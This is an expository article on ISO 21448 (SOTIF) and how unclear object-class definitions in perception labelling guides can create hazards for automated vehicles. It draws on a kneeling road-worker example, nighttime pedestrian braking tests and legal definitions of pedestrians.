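# Unclear object classes and unknown scenarios in automated-driving perception under ISO 21448 (SOTIF)

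## What ISO 21448 covers and how a vehicle learns object classes

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for vehicles that sense their surroundings and act on what they sense. It covers cases where a vehicle could hurt someone although no part of it has failed, because its developers left gaps in its specification or because its sensors and software cannot handle the road conditions they meet. Engineers shorten "safety of the intended functionality" to SOTIF.

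A company that builds an automated vehicle might have a labelling guide, which tells annotators how to mark each object in recorded images with a class such as "pedestrian" or "rider". Suppose the guide does not specify whether a person working on the road is a pedestrian. One annotator might mark a road worker kneeling in a coned-off lane as a pedestrian while another leaves the worker unmarked, and the vehicle's software would learn from both. Could this gap in the guide lead to a collision even if every sensor and line of code works as built, and would a company that follows ISO 21448 find the gap in time?

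In June 2026 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, recalled vehicles after 13 incidents in which they drove into closed highway construction zones, as Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo recalls 3,871 Robotaxis after cars drove into active construction zones* (2026). It makes the example of the kneeling worker more plausible, but it isn't evidence about class definitions, because entering a closed zone is a different failure from misjudging a person inside it.

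### From the sensor to the brake

The standard includes a "Sense-Plan-Act" model of an automated vehicle, in which the vehicle senses the road, plans a path and then steers, brakes or accelerates. Most descriptions of the technology follow the same order.

Automated vehicles usually combine cameras, lidar and radar. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) describes the camera as the sensor used to recognise and classify objects. Lidar, which times reflected laser pulses, measures three-dimensional shape accurately. Radar measures range and speed and works best of the three in bad weather. Lidar will probably show the kneeling worker as a low, compact shape that could be several things, while the vest and tools show up mainly in the camera image. Perception software then turns the raw data into a list of objects, each with a position, size,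 speed and class.

Planning software uses the list of objects to predict what each one will do next. A traffic cone will stay put, but a pedestrian may move, so a cautious planner slows down or leaves more room. The last stage makes the vehicle follow the chosen path.

Real systems have blurred these boundaries. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a network that fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects, semantics and "rich embeddings" (lists of numbers that carry more detail than a class name), and a decoder that uses all three. Other developers go further and train one "end-to-end" network. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, separates end-to-end models that map sensor data straight to actions from those also trained with supervision on perception. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are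 more similar than people think* reports that Tesla scrapped its older code for an end-to-end design, but that the gap between the two companies is much smaller than fans of either suppose. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software warned of the risks of relying on a single end-to-end system. Waymo has a commercial interest in this warning because it competes with companies that rely on such systems.

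An unclear class, such as that of the kneeling worker, matters most where software passes explicit classes to a planner or where the network learns from annotators' labels. A network trained only on driving actions may have no "pedestrian" output. It still has to react to the worker, but a labelling guide has less influence on how it does so.

### How a model learns a class

A perception model usually learns what a pedestrian looks like through supervised learning, not from a pixel-by-pixel description written by a programmer. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) breaks this method into stages. Developers define a concept and record scenes that contain examples of it. Human labellers interpret the recordings and mark the examples. A training process adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels, and developers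 test it on further labelled recordings. On the road, the finished model processes new scenes that have no labels.

Their sample definition of a pedestrian is any person "within a road", except riders and people inside vehicles. The kneeling worker is a person and neither a rider nor an occupant, but two sensible annotators could disagree about whether a lane that cones have closed to traffic is still "within a road".

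A little arithmetic shows what the model makes of their disagreement. Suppose that many images of kneeling workers look alike, and that annotators have marked a fraction q of them as pedestrians. For each image the model outputs a probability p that the figure is a pedestrian. A common training penalty is −log p if the label reads "pedestrian" and −log(1 − p) if it does not, so the average penalty over these images is

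−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p).

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives p = q, so with enough data and capacity, the model reproduces the annotators' split. If they labeled 40% of the kneeling workers as pedestrians, it outputs 0.4 for every one of them. If the software then discards pedestrian detections below 0.5, it misses all the kneeling workers, including those like the 40% that annotators labeled as pedestrians. Real training is messier, and developers can choose a lower threshold, but this simplified case shows how partial disagreement among annotators can lead to a consistent error in the model.

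Missing labels harm training because detection models commonly treat anything unlabeled as background. If a worker on the road is unlabeled, the model is trained to classify that part of the image as background.

Czarnecki and Salay describe similar influences without calculations. Conceptual uncertainty, their term for a definition that people can interpret differently, makes developers unsure which scenes to collect and labellers more likely to disagree. Both effects leave more doubt about what the model has learned. They propose measuring this uncertainty through expert review or statistics on labelling disagreement. Their position paper presents these influences as plausible but does not measure their strength.

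A better labelling guide would help. The guide for *SearchAD* (2026), a dataset of rare objects in driving images, has an entry for construction workers. A helmet or a high-visibility vest is enough to qualify, a worker inside a vehicle usually does not count, and police officers, firefighters and refuse collectors in vests are listed as lookalikes to exclude. These rules would settle how to label the kneeling worker in most cases, but they might not settle how to label a surveyor in a plain jacket. *Ambiguous Annotations* (2024) makes the general point that even the most detailed description of a class as varied as pedestrians leaves some cases out.

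### Faults, and hazards without a fault

Some researchers suspect that the difficulty has a more basic cause than careless drafting. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) asked "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" Following earlier work by Spanfelner and colleagues, they answered that rules can only partly define such human categories and that examples are needed for the rest. Partial rules still help. For example, if no pedestrian is taller than nine feet, software can reject a twelve-foot "pedestrian". But no rule of that sort determines how software should classify the worker.

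Salay and colleagues examined ISO 26262, the established standard for functional safety in cars. It is based on the assumption that developers have fully specified what each component should do and can check each stage of the design against that specification. A training set is a poor substitute for a specification because it is always incomplete. Salay and colleagues also observe that a trained model is "correct by construction" with respect to its training set, up to the limits of the model and the learning method. If the annotators left the kneeling workers unmarked, a model that ignores kneeling workers is therefore correct with respect to its training set.

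ISO 21448 is meant to fill that gap. Functional safety, as ISO (2022) restates it from ISO 26262, is the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. SOTIF is the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies, meaning shortfalls in the specification or in technical capability. Developers applying ISO 26262 assume that the intended function is safe and look for departures from it, whereas under ISO 21448 they have to question the intended function itself. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) summarizes the difference as "correct but inadequate function".

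Possenti and colleagues use this distinction to classify sensor problems. A dead camera pixel, a lidar laser that has lost power, a misaligned radar and a software bug are faults under ISO 26262. Rain, snow or fog that scatters light falls under ISO 21448, because the sensor itself has no fault. The kneeling worker fits neither list, because their taxonomy covers only the sensors. On a clear day with a clean lens, the problem is in what the software has learned to classify as a person, which fits better under ISO 21448 than ISO 26262.

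The distinction between functional insufficiencies and systematic faults is partly a convention. ISO acknowledges in the standard's introduction that the former could be counted among the latter, but treats them separately because they need different remedies. Salay and colleagues list a bad training set among the faults specific to machine learning, so a company might classify the same missing label either way. The road worker's safety depends on someone looking for that missing label, and a search for deviations from the specification will not find it if the specification doesn't cover road workers.

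ISO 21448 applies where safety depends on situational awareness that a vehicle derives from complex sensors and processing algorithms. It covers emergency intervention systems, such as automatic emergency braking, and driving automation from level 1, where the system assists with steering or speed, to level 5, where it drives everywhere without help. It also covers foreseeable misuse and remote assistance that can affect the vehicle's decisions. It excludes cyberattacks, direct harm from the technology (such as eye damage from a lidar beam), deliberate abuse, and functions like airbags for which trusted test methods already exist.

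ISO 21448 explicitly addresses machine learning. Its introduction gives three example causes of hazardous behaviour in a system without faults: the system cannot perceive its environment correctly, it lacks robustness to varied inputs or conditions, or its decision-making produces unexpected behaviour. According to the introduction, these factors are relevant "in particular" to systems that use machine learning. The corresponding sentence in the 2021 draft was weaker, and the draft's table of causes had no separate row for artificial intelligence. The 2022 table has one, which assigns "functional insufficiencies of artificial intelligence-based algorithms" to ISO 21448.

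In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations in Autonomous Driving Perception*, Pavlitska and colleagues (2026) compared standards, including ISO/PAS 8800, a newer specification for AI in road vehicles, against five limitations of neural networks. They credited ISO 21448 with covering generalisation, plausibility and robustness, and ISO 26262 with covering none of the five. Clarity of class definitions is not among the five limitations, and the introduction and scope of ISO 21448 do not mention labels or object classes. The view that ISO 21448 covers unclear classes is therefore an interpretation of its general terms, though a fairly safe one.

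### Editions and access

The first version, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), was narrower. ISO wrote it as a "publicly available specification" for emergency braking and driver assistance at levels 1 and 2. Developers could also consider it for higher levels, though these might need additional measures. At levels 1 and 2, a human driver is supposed to be watching and may see the kneeling worker even if the car fails to detect one.

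The full standard replaced it in June 2022. It runs to 181 pages, reworks the definitions and adds a clause on what developers must do once vehicles are in use. It also extends the scope to all levels of automation, including the higher levels, where there is no driver to catch an error in perception.

ISO is preparing a second edition of ISO 21448. DIN, the German standards body, dates the start of the project to 14 October 2025, and ISO moved it to the early working-draft stage on 3 July 2026. The scope statement registered for the new edition is so far the same as the old one. ISO is also revising the ISO 26262 series, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, and a working draft of its vocabulary is dated March 2026.

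ISO sells the 2022 text for 227 Swiss francs, and a free preview contains the introduction, scope and definitions. Public discussion of the remaining clauses and annexes relies on papers that report parts of the paid text. For example, *PCICF* (2025) reports a case from the standard in which detection algorithms ignore a skateboarder because the skateboarder moves faster than the pedestrians in the training data. These second-hand accounts are useful, but a paraphrase can omit the conditions that ISO attached to an example.

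### The argument in five steps

The worry about the kneeling worker can now be put as an argument:

1. What a vehicle does near an object depends on the class that its software assigns to the object.
2. The software learns the class from labels, and annotators choose labels by a written definition. If the definition is unclear, they label the same kind of person inconsistently or not at all.
3. Such labels make perception worse for the people concerned.
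4. In some scenarios the worse perception leads to hazardous behaviour.
5. Tests that use the same definition fail to reveal the problem.

Steps 1 to 4 describe a hazard, and step 5 explains why it could remain until the vehicle is on the road. In ISO 21448's terms, the unclear definition would be a functional insufficiency, and the worker's presence would be part of the triggering condition that activates it. The outcome would be an unknown hazardous scenario, which is one of the four areas into which the standard sorts scenarios.

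The argument needs every step, and each can fail. A vehicle that brakes for any solid object in its path does not need to know that the object is a person, which weakens step 1. Annotators may develop a shared habit for cases the guide does not cover, which would make their labels consistent. A model may learn enough from ordinary pedestrians to recognise a kneeling one despite some bad labels. A planner may give cones so much room that the mistake never matters.

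Step 5 is the least intuitive, so a hypothetical example may help. A test set contains 1,000 people labelled as pedestrians and 20 unlabelled road workers. Model A detects 950 of the labelled pedestrians and none of the workers. Model B detects the same 950 pedestrians and all 20 workers. Both have a recall of 95%, recall being the share of labelled pedestrians that a model detects. Precision, the share of a model's detections that match a label, is 100% for A but 950 out of 970, or 97.9%, for B, because each detected worker counts as a false alarm. A team that chooses between the models on these scores will therefore ship A, even though B detects the workers and A does not.

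This holds only for tests that score a model against labels. If engineers put a kneeling dummy in a closed lane on a test track and watch whether the car stops, the labelling guide does not affect the result. But someone has to think of that test first, and a team whose written definitions never mention road workers may have less reason to.

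## Functional insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them

ISO 21448 links a shortcoming in a design to an injured person through a chain of defined terms, and a gap in a labelling guide concerns the standard only if it has a place in that chain. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, quote the definitions clause by clause. From cause to injury, the terms are:

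1. A functional insufficiency is either a specification insufficiency or a performance insufficiency. A specification insufficiency is a specification, "possibly incomplete", that contributes to hazardous behaviour when a triggering condition activates it. A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability that contributes to hazardous behaviour in the same way.
2. A triggering condition is a specific condition of a scenario that sets off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour.
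3. Hazardous behaviour is a term that ISO uses throughout but does not define. Failing to brake for a person is a typical case.
4. A hazard is a potential source of harm that the vehicle's hazardous behaviour causes, such as the prospect of hitting that person.
5. Harm is physical injury or damage to a person's health. Damage to property does not count.

A hazard, such as a car failing to brake, can cause harm only in a scenario where it can reach someone. ISO calls this combination of hazard and scenario a "hazardous event". Even then, that person may jump clear, so ISO counts controllability, the ability of the people involved to avoid the harm, as a component of risk, along with the severity of the harm, the exposure to scenarios where it could happen, and the probability of meeting a triggering condition.

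These definitions classify a shortcoming by its effects. A vague or even contradictory labelling guide contains no functional insufficiency as long as these flaws never contribute to hazardous behaviour. A team therefore cannot tell from the guide alone whether the missing rule about road workers is a functional insufficiency. To show that it is, the team has to find at least one scenario in which the missing rule makes the vehicle behave dangerously.

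An insufficiency can belong to the whole vehicle or to an element, which is ISO's word for a component such as a sensor or a piece of software. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, give examples at both levels. If developers specify braking that is too gentle for a scenario, the specification insufficiency is at vehicle level, because a car that meets the specification will still hit something. If they specify a detection range that is too short for the roads in the operational design domain (ODD, the conditions in which the system is designed to work), the specification insufficiency is at element level. A detector that misses too many obstacles has a performance insufficiency at element level, and a van whose brakes cannot stop it in time on a wet slope would have one at vehicle level. Hazardous behaviour, however, exists only at vehicle level.

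### From missed images to a failure to brake

Overlooking the kneeling worker in a single camera image usually causes no harm, because the detector gets another image a fraction of a second later. ISO's chain cannot express this, so Czarnecki and Kuwajima add time to it. Their model, STEAM (SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model), describes sequences of errors. A "hazardous error pattern" specifies which sequences are dangerous, for example by the total time the detector misses an obstacle during the approach, whether in one stretch or several.

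Suppose a car drives at 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second, towards a worker who comes into view 50 metres ahead. If the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it needs

v² / 2a = 11.1² / 12 ≈ 10.3 metres

to stop. It can therefore travel another 39.7 metres, which takes about 3.6 seconds, before braking comes too late. With ten images per second and no other delays, the detector can miss the worker in 35 images in a row and the car will still stop. A 36th miss leads to a collision.

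The misses must also propagate through the rest of the software to affect driving. In STEAM, a sequence of perception errors can cause a sequence of prediction errors, which can cause a sequence of planning errors, and only the planning errors directly change the vehicle's behaviour. If the detector misses a worker, the prediction software doesn't predict the worker's movements, and the planner plots a path straight down the lane. Each stage can also absorb the error. For example, a planner can make up for the distance lost during a short lapse by braking harder.

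The accompanying method, MoSAFE (Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors), works backwards along the chain. Engineers start with the behaviour they want, such as braking for a stationary vehicle, and apply guide words like "no", "more" and "less" to list the ways it could go wrong. They put each deviation into a simple model of the car and the road to see how severe the outcome is. They then use a more detailed model of the software to look for the weakest precondition, which is the broadest condition on the detector's errors that is still enough to produce the deviation. In the example above, it is a run of 36 missed images. Where an exact answer is impractical, they use a conservative approximation. The result is an upper limit on how often the detector may produce the dangerous pattern.

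Czarnecki and Kuwajima also sort the conditions of a scenario by what they affect. The presence of an obstacle changes both the camera image and the chance of injury. The obstacle's colour changes only the image, while road friction changes the stopping distance but not the image. A triggering condition must affect the system's input. Under this scheme, a worker's clothing can therefore be a triggering condition but a slippery road cannot, at least for a system that relies on a camera. They mention an object's "unusual appearance" as a possible contributor to a missed detection, and much of what makes road workers unusual is their appearance.

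### A definition that omits the worker

An annotation guide might define a pedestrian as a person who walks or stands on or near a road because no one thought about people who kneel or work there. Annotators would then leave most kneeling workers unlabelled, and the detector would learn to ignore them.

The definition is then the functional insufficiency at element level, and a worker kneeling in an open lane is the triggering condition. The hazardous behaviour is a failure to brake, the hazard is a possible collision, and the harm is any resulting injury to the worker.

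An error that comes from a definition is likely to repeat from one image to the next, because the worker looks much the same in each. If a detector's learned score for such figures falls below the cut-off, it will miss the worker every time. Real detectors are less uniform than this, since a figure grows and changes as the car approaches, but their misses of this kind are still not independent. If they were, a detector that missed the worker in 60% of images would have a 0.6³⁶ chance of missing 36 in a row, or about one in a hundred million. Misses that the detector learned from its labels may therefore last longer than random misses, which tend to be interrupted by a detection within a few seconds.

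STEAM is difficult to apply here because of how it defines "error". Czarnecki and Kuwajima take the definition from ISO 26262, where an error is a discrepancy between a computed value and the "true, specified or theoretically correct" one. For perception, they measure it against ground truth. The true and specified values usually agree, but they differ for the unlabelled worker, because a person is in the lane and the labels record background. A company that takes its labels as ground truth will find no error in any of the 36 images and will not count them toward its limit on hazardous error patterns. To use the method on this case, it would need some other record of where the people were.

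### A clear definition and reflective clothing

Some cars fail to brake for a person crossing a road at night in reflective clothing, even though nobody would doubt that the person is a pedestrian. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body, tested this on three small SUVs from model year 2023: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. Kidd and Spivey (2025) report in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* that all three used forward-facing cameras and that two also had radar.

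Each car approached a crosswalk at 40 km/h in the dark while an adult dummy crossed from the near side or the far side. The researchers dressed the dummy in black, in white, in black with a reflective running jacket, or in black with reflective strips three centimetres wide on its limbs and joints. They set the lighting at the crosswalk to 0, 10 or 20 lux (the US government recommends 20). They tested every combination with low beams, but used high beams only with the black outfit on an unlit road. They ran each test up to three times.

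The cars hit the dummy in 59% of 167 runs. The Honda hit it in 84% of its runs and the Mazda in 88%, but the Subaru in only 2%, which was a single run. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed for each outfit. The low-beam results for the Honda and the Mazda were:

| Vehicle | Road lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
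|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for the strips, although under 20 lux the Mazda lost 84% of its speed before reaching a dummy in plain black. The Honda's results on the unlit road are weaker evidence about clothing, because with low beams it didn't slow for any outfit there. The Subaru stopped for every outfit at every level of lighting, except in the one run with strips at 10 lux.

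The sample was small, with three cars and a handful of runs per test condition, and Kidd and Spivey did no statistical tests. They don't know why the strips had this effect, but they guess that the software processed strips on black clothing as separate segments and not as a whole human form. They conclude that either the hardware is insufficient or the detection algorithms are "too brittle" for the ways pedestrians vary in appearance. The Subaru's results show that the task was possible for a production car of that year.

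Real workwear has its reflective strips on bright fluorescent cloth, which might preserve the outline of the body. Kidd and Spivey left that question to later research, and two motoring clubs have since partly answered it. The American Automobile Association (AAA) tested four sedans from model years 2024 and 2025 at 25 mph (40 km/h), using a dummy in ANSI Class 3 clothing, which ConsumerAffairs' *Pedestrian safety tech improving, but still inconsistent at night, AAA finds* describes as the gear that roadside assistance workers typically wear. In daylight the clothing did not worsen performance, and the cars avoided a collision 95% of the time, according to AAA (2025). At night its effect ranged from better avoidance to "complete loss of detection". Overall, the share of night-time collisions avoided rose from zero in AAA's 2019 tests to 60% in 2025.

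The German motoring club ADAC tested six cars in the dark, including a Tesla Model Y, a BYD Seal and a Mercedes CLA. mobiFlip's *ADAC-Studie* (2026) reports that all six braked in time for an adult in an ordinary high-visibility vest, but almost all reacted too late or not at all to standardised reflective workwear. Every car also detected a child dummy in dark clothes, but nearly all failed when the dummy wore reflective clothing and a school bag. Darkness alone therefore can't explain the failures. ADAC set a separate reference speed for each car, so the results can't be used to rank the models.

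ADAC suspects that the cause lies less in the sensors than in how the software classifies road users, and that updates could fix many of the problems. Its suspicion concerns emergency braking in ordinary cars and may not apply to a robotaxi with lidar, which has another way to measure the shape of a body in the dark.

The case of the reflective worker looks like a performance insufficiency: the class is clear, the capability falls short, and clothing and darkness together form the triggering condition. The tests cannot show what the manufacturers specified, so they cannot rule out a specification insufficiency as well. IIHS notes that the dummies in its standard test wear black shirts and blue trousers, and Kidd and Spivey warn that strict requirements for test mannequins may encourage narrow designs. If a manufacturer wrote its requirements around that mannequin and never mentioned reflective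 clothing, the car has both insufficiencies, even though its definition of a pedestrian is clear.

### Whether an unclear definition is a specification insufficiency

The case of the kneeling worker fits ISO's definition of a specification insufficiency almost exactly, because the labelling guide is a specification, it is incomplete, and it contributes to hazardous behaviour in some scenario. An engineer trained in functional safety might still call it a systematic fault, because someone wrote a bad document and the same failure will follow every time. ISO accepts this and says only that the remedies differ. For labels, asking whether anyone departed from an instruction makes that answer more precise.

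If the guide states that road workers are pedestrians but hurried annotators skip them, a reviewer who compares the labels with the guide will catch the mistake. ISO 26262 handles this kind of problem well. If the guide does not mention road workers, the same comparison finds no mistake. A vague rule falls between these two cases, as when annotators have to decide whether a coned-off lane is still "within a road". ISO allows for this overlap by accepting that the process of working out requirements can include aspects of both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

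A harder objection is that a trained detector has no real specification, so specification insufficiencies can't be separated from performance insufficiencies. ISO defines the intended functionality as the "specified functionality", which assumes that someone has specified it. As the previous section described, Salay and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully do this for a category like pedestrians. If the only firm requirement is that the vehicle must not hit people, a car that fails to detect the kneeling worker has failed to meet it, and the problem looks like a performance insufficiency of the whole vehicle. At the level of the detector, the same problem looks like a gap in the class definition.

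It can be hard to tell whether a failure came from the specification or from the system's performance. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a robotaxi that drove into the articulated bus ahead of it. The robotaxi had detected both halves of the bus but tracked only the front half. The developers may never have specified that a bus can bend, or they may have specified it and the tracking software couldn't handle it.

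A thought experiment can help identify the insufficiency in at least some cases. If the dangerous behaviour would remain with a much better detector and unlimited data but the same definition, the definition is at fault. The kneeling worker meets this test for a specification insufficiency, because even a perfect learner would reproduce the annotators' split. The reverse test keeps the detector and improves the definition. Stating in the guide that people in reflective strips are pedestrians would not change the Honda's behaviour if its annotators had already been labelling such people correctly.

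Either change will help in some cases. A few bad labels might cause a weak detector, but not a strong one, to miss a kneeling worker. When that happens, the class definition and the detector both contribute to the hazardous behaviour. ISO 21448 permits this because an insufficiency only has to contribute, and the standard's definitions don't make the two kinds mutually exclusive.

The classification matters because it determines the fix. A company that mistakes an unclear definition for weak performance will probably collect more images and have them labelled using the same annotation guide. However many images it adds, the new labels will contain the same disagreement as the old ones. So the classification seems right wherever the guide in practice decides what the detector should output. The argument is weaker for a system that learns mostly from driving actions.

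### Problems with the definitions themselves

The definition of functional insufficiency relies on the term "hazardous behaviour", which neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines. Putze and colleagues tried to reconstruct its meaning from the diagrams in ISO 21448, which show that functional insufficiencies cause hazardous behaviour and that this behaviour may lead to a hazard. But the definitions of functional insufficiency and hazard already rely on hazardous behaviour, so the reconstruction is circular. They conclude that even SOTIF, the standard's central term, has no clear definition.

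ISO 21448 explains a "scenario" partly by reference to a "situation", which it does not define. It borrows the term "exposure" from ISO 26262, where it refers to failure modes, although SOTIF concerns hazards that arise without a failure. Its concept of controllability covers only people's reactions, which makes little sense for a vehicle with no driver.

They remove the circularity by defining a hazard as any potential source of harm, as in an older ISO guide for writers of standards, and hazardous behaviour as behaviour of the functionality that can lead to a hazard. They stress that behaviour includes omissions, such as not adjusting the distance to the truck ahead when ice might fall from its roof. The new definition of hazardous behaviour is very broad, though, because almost anything a car does can lead to a potential source of harm somewhere.

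Because of this gap, teams may assess the road worker's case differently. Suppose a car fails to detect the worker and passes half a metre away at full speed, without touching anyone. One team may record hazardous behaviour and look for its cause in the labels. Another may record an uneventful drive and therefore not yet count the omission in the guide as a functional insufficiency. Regulators also rely on the standard. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires assessors to be competent in ISO 21448, and Putze and colleagues report that a German ordinance accepts compliance with ISO 21448 as proof of a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

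Koopman and Widen argue instead that ISO 21448 presumes developers can make a specification complete enough for acceptable safety before they release the vehicle. The standard allows for gaps in requirements, which developers are meant to find by repeated experiment. Still, the presumption looks optimistic if rules can only ever partly define a category like "pedestrian". It doesn't require a perfect specification, however, because the standard's aim is the absence of unreasonable risk, and the standard also provides for monitoring incidents once vehicles are on the road.

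Their criticism of what the standards count as a loss is harder to answer. The San Francisco fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency crews. No one could definitively show that any of these incidents had injured a person, but they delayed and distracted responders. A robotaxi that stops at the cones because its software cannot interpret a kneeling figure would be a similar case. Because it has hurt nobody, the blocked lane would not count as harm under ISO's definition, even if an ambulance were waiting behind the robotaxi.

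## What counts as a pedestrian in law, in prediction and in datasets

Closing the gap in the labelling guide requires deciding whether the kneeling worker is a pedestrian. The answer depends on what the vehicle will use the class for. It can use the class to determine its duties towards the person, such as giving way at a crossing, to predict where the person will be a few seconds later, and to estimate how badly a collision would injure them.

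In terms of injury risk, the worker belongs with pedestrians. *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (Mori, Brown and Peters, 2023) separates "vulnerable road users", such as pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, from people in cars, which have crush zones that absorb part of an impact. A worker on foot has no such protection, and kneeling may make the injuries worse because the bumper would strike higher on the body.

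Pedestrians are hard to predict because they change speed and direction quickly, but most of them are on their way somewhere. A road worker may stay within one square metre for twenty minutes and then step backwards into the open lane to make room for an excavator. If the worker starts one metre from the lane and moves at a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, they reach it in 0.7 seconds, during which a car at 40 km/h covers about 8 metres. A car that starts braking when the worker begins to move needs the 10.3 metres calculated in the previous section, but it needs about 18 metres if its planner reacts only once the worker is in the lane. Software trained on how people move at crossings and on pavements may not predict the step, much as the detectors in ISO's skateboarder example did not account for a person moving so fast.

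Flaggers have different duties from everyone else on foot, and in some places they can order a driver to stop rather than just ask, as a pedestrian can.

### The Vienna Convention

The United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), usually called the Vienna Convention, commits its members to a common set of traffic rules. Its first article, as originally signed, has 27 lettered definitions, including "moped" and "semi-trailer" but not "pedestrian".

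The treaty's rules for pedestrians fit road workers badly. Article 20 requires pedestrians to use the pavement where there is one, and not to "linger or stop on the carriageway unnecessarily" once they have started to cross. Article 25 bans them from motorways, so a worker repairing a motorway would be breaking the rules if treated simply as a pedestrian. Article 34 avoids this by letting each country decide how far people "working on the construction, repair or maintenance of the road" are exempt from the rules of the road, provided they take the necessary precautions. The exemption also covers drivers of road-building equipment. Article 34 does not settle whether road workers are pedestrians.

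A driver's most important duty applies whether or not a kneeling worker counts as a pedestrian. Article 7 of the treaty forbids road users to endanger "persons", and Article 13 requires drivers to be able to stop "short of any foreseeable obstruction". The duties that drivers owe specifically to pedestrians mostly concern crossings, so they would rarely apply to a kneeling worker anyway. Hitting the worker therefore breaks the rules under any definition of a pedestrian, and a company can't defend a missed detection by arguing that the treaty doesn't define the term.

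For flaggers the class matters more. Under Article 6, road users must promptly obey "authorized officials directing traffic", whose instructions take precedence over signs, traffic lights and the ordinary rules. The treaty recommends three signals for countries to adopt:

- An arm raised upright means "attention, stop".
- One or both arms held out horizontally stop traffic that would cut across them.
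- A swinging red light stops the road users it points at.

The officials must also be easy to identify at a distance, both by day and at night. But the treaty does not define "authorized official" either, so whether a road worker with a flag is one depends on national law.

A European agreement of 1971 supplements the Convention and partly fills the gap. An amendment printed in the Dutch treaty series, the Tractatenblad, lists people who "shall be treated as pedestrians". The list includes people who push a pram, a wheelchair, a cycle or a moped, and disabled people in wheelchairs that they propel themselves or that move at walking pace. It covers two of the groups that trouble annotators, but not people who work on the road.

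### German law

Section 25 of Germany's road traffic regulations, the Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO), covers pedestrians and applies to anyone who "goes on foot" (*wer zu Fuß geht*). That includes people who take a vehicle along, such as someone pushing a bicycle. Under section 24, a wheelchair that its user or a helper pushes is not a vehicle, and the rules for pedestrians apply to it. Users of other wheelchairs may go wherever pedestrians may, at walking pace. Section 26 requires drivers to let all these people cross at a pedestrian crossing.

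The kneeling worker is arguably on foot, but is in a part of the road closed by barrier boards, which people on foot may not enter under section 25. Section 35 covers workers separately, without using the word "pedestrian" for them. It allows vehicles that build, maintain or clean roads to drive and stop on any part of the road, in any direction, if the work requires it and they carry white-red-white markings. People who work with these vehicles must wear conspicuous warning clothing when they are "outside pavements and barriers" (*außerhalb von Gehwegen und Absperrungen*).

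Under that rule, a worker behind a barrier does not need a vest, although workplace safety rules may still require one. Someone working lawfully in a closed lane could therefore fall outside the definition of a construction worker in labelling guides that identify workers by dress, such as the *SearchAD* guide.

The sections on who may direct traffic do not mention road workers. In the 2023 text from the Bundesministerium der Justiz, section 36 makes police officers' signals binding, and section 36a does the same for certain officials who escort special transports. A careful driver would still heed a road worker's flag as a warning, but neither section makes it binding.

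### American law and crash records

Section 467 of California's Vehicle Code defines a pedestrian as a person who is afoot or who uses human-powered transport other than a bicycle, so a skateboarder counts. The definition also includes people who use a powered wheelchair because of a disability. A kneeling worker presumably still counts as afoot.

Section 21367 of the same code lets highway authorities and their contractors control traffic around road works, including by having a person direct it. Disobeying that person is unlawful. A flagger in California is therefore a pedestrian whom drivers must obey, while the two German sections give a flagger no such power. Florida's code comes closest to answering the question about the kneeling worker. Its section 316.079 requires drivers, once a sign or flagger has warned them, to yield to pedestrians and flaggers engaged in road maintenance or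 construction, so it counts road workers on foot as pedestrians.

The Fatality Analysis Reporting System, the federal census of fatal crashes, classifies people by how they were travelling. It has no code for road workers, so it records a worker killed on foot as a pedestrian. This applies even if the worker was kneeling, because the pedestrian category includes people who were sitting or lying down. A worker on a road roller counts as the occupant of a "working motor vehicle", and a wheelchair user as a person on a "personal conveyance". Other fields record what the person was doing and whether the injury happened at work. A company that estimates pedestrian risk from the headline figures will get one number for shoppers and road workers combined, and must use these other fields to separate them.

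### Rules for automated vehicles

In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. There are two because countries belong to different treaties on vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks such rules, lists the regulations as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. They rely more on a company's safety management, written safety case and monitoring on the road than on fixed pass-fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026).

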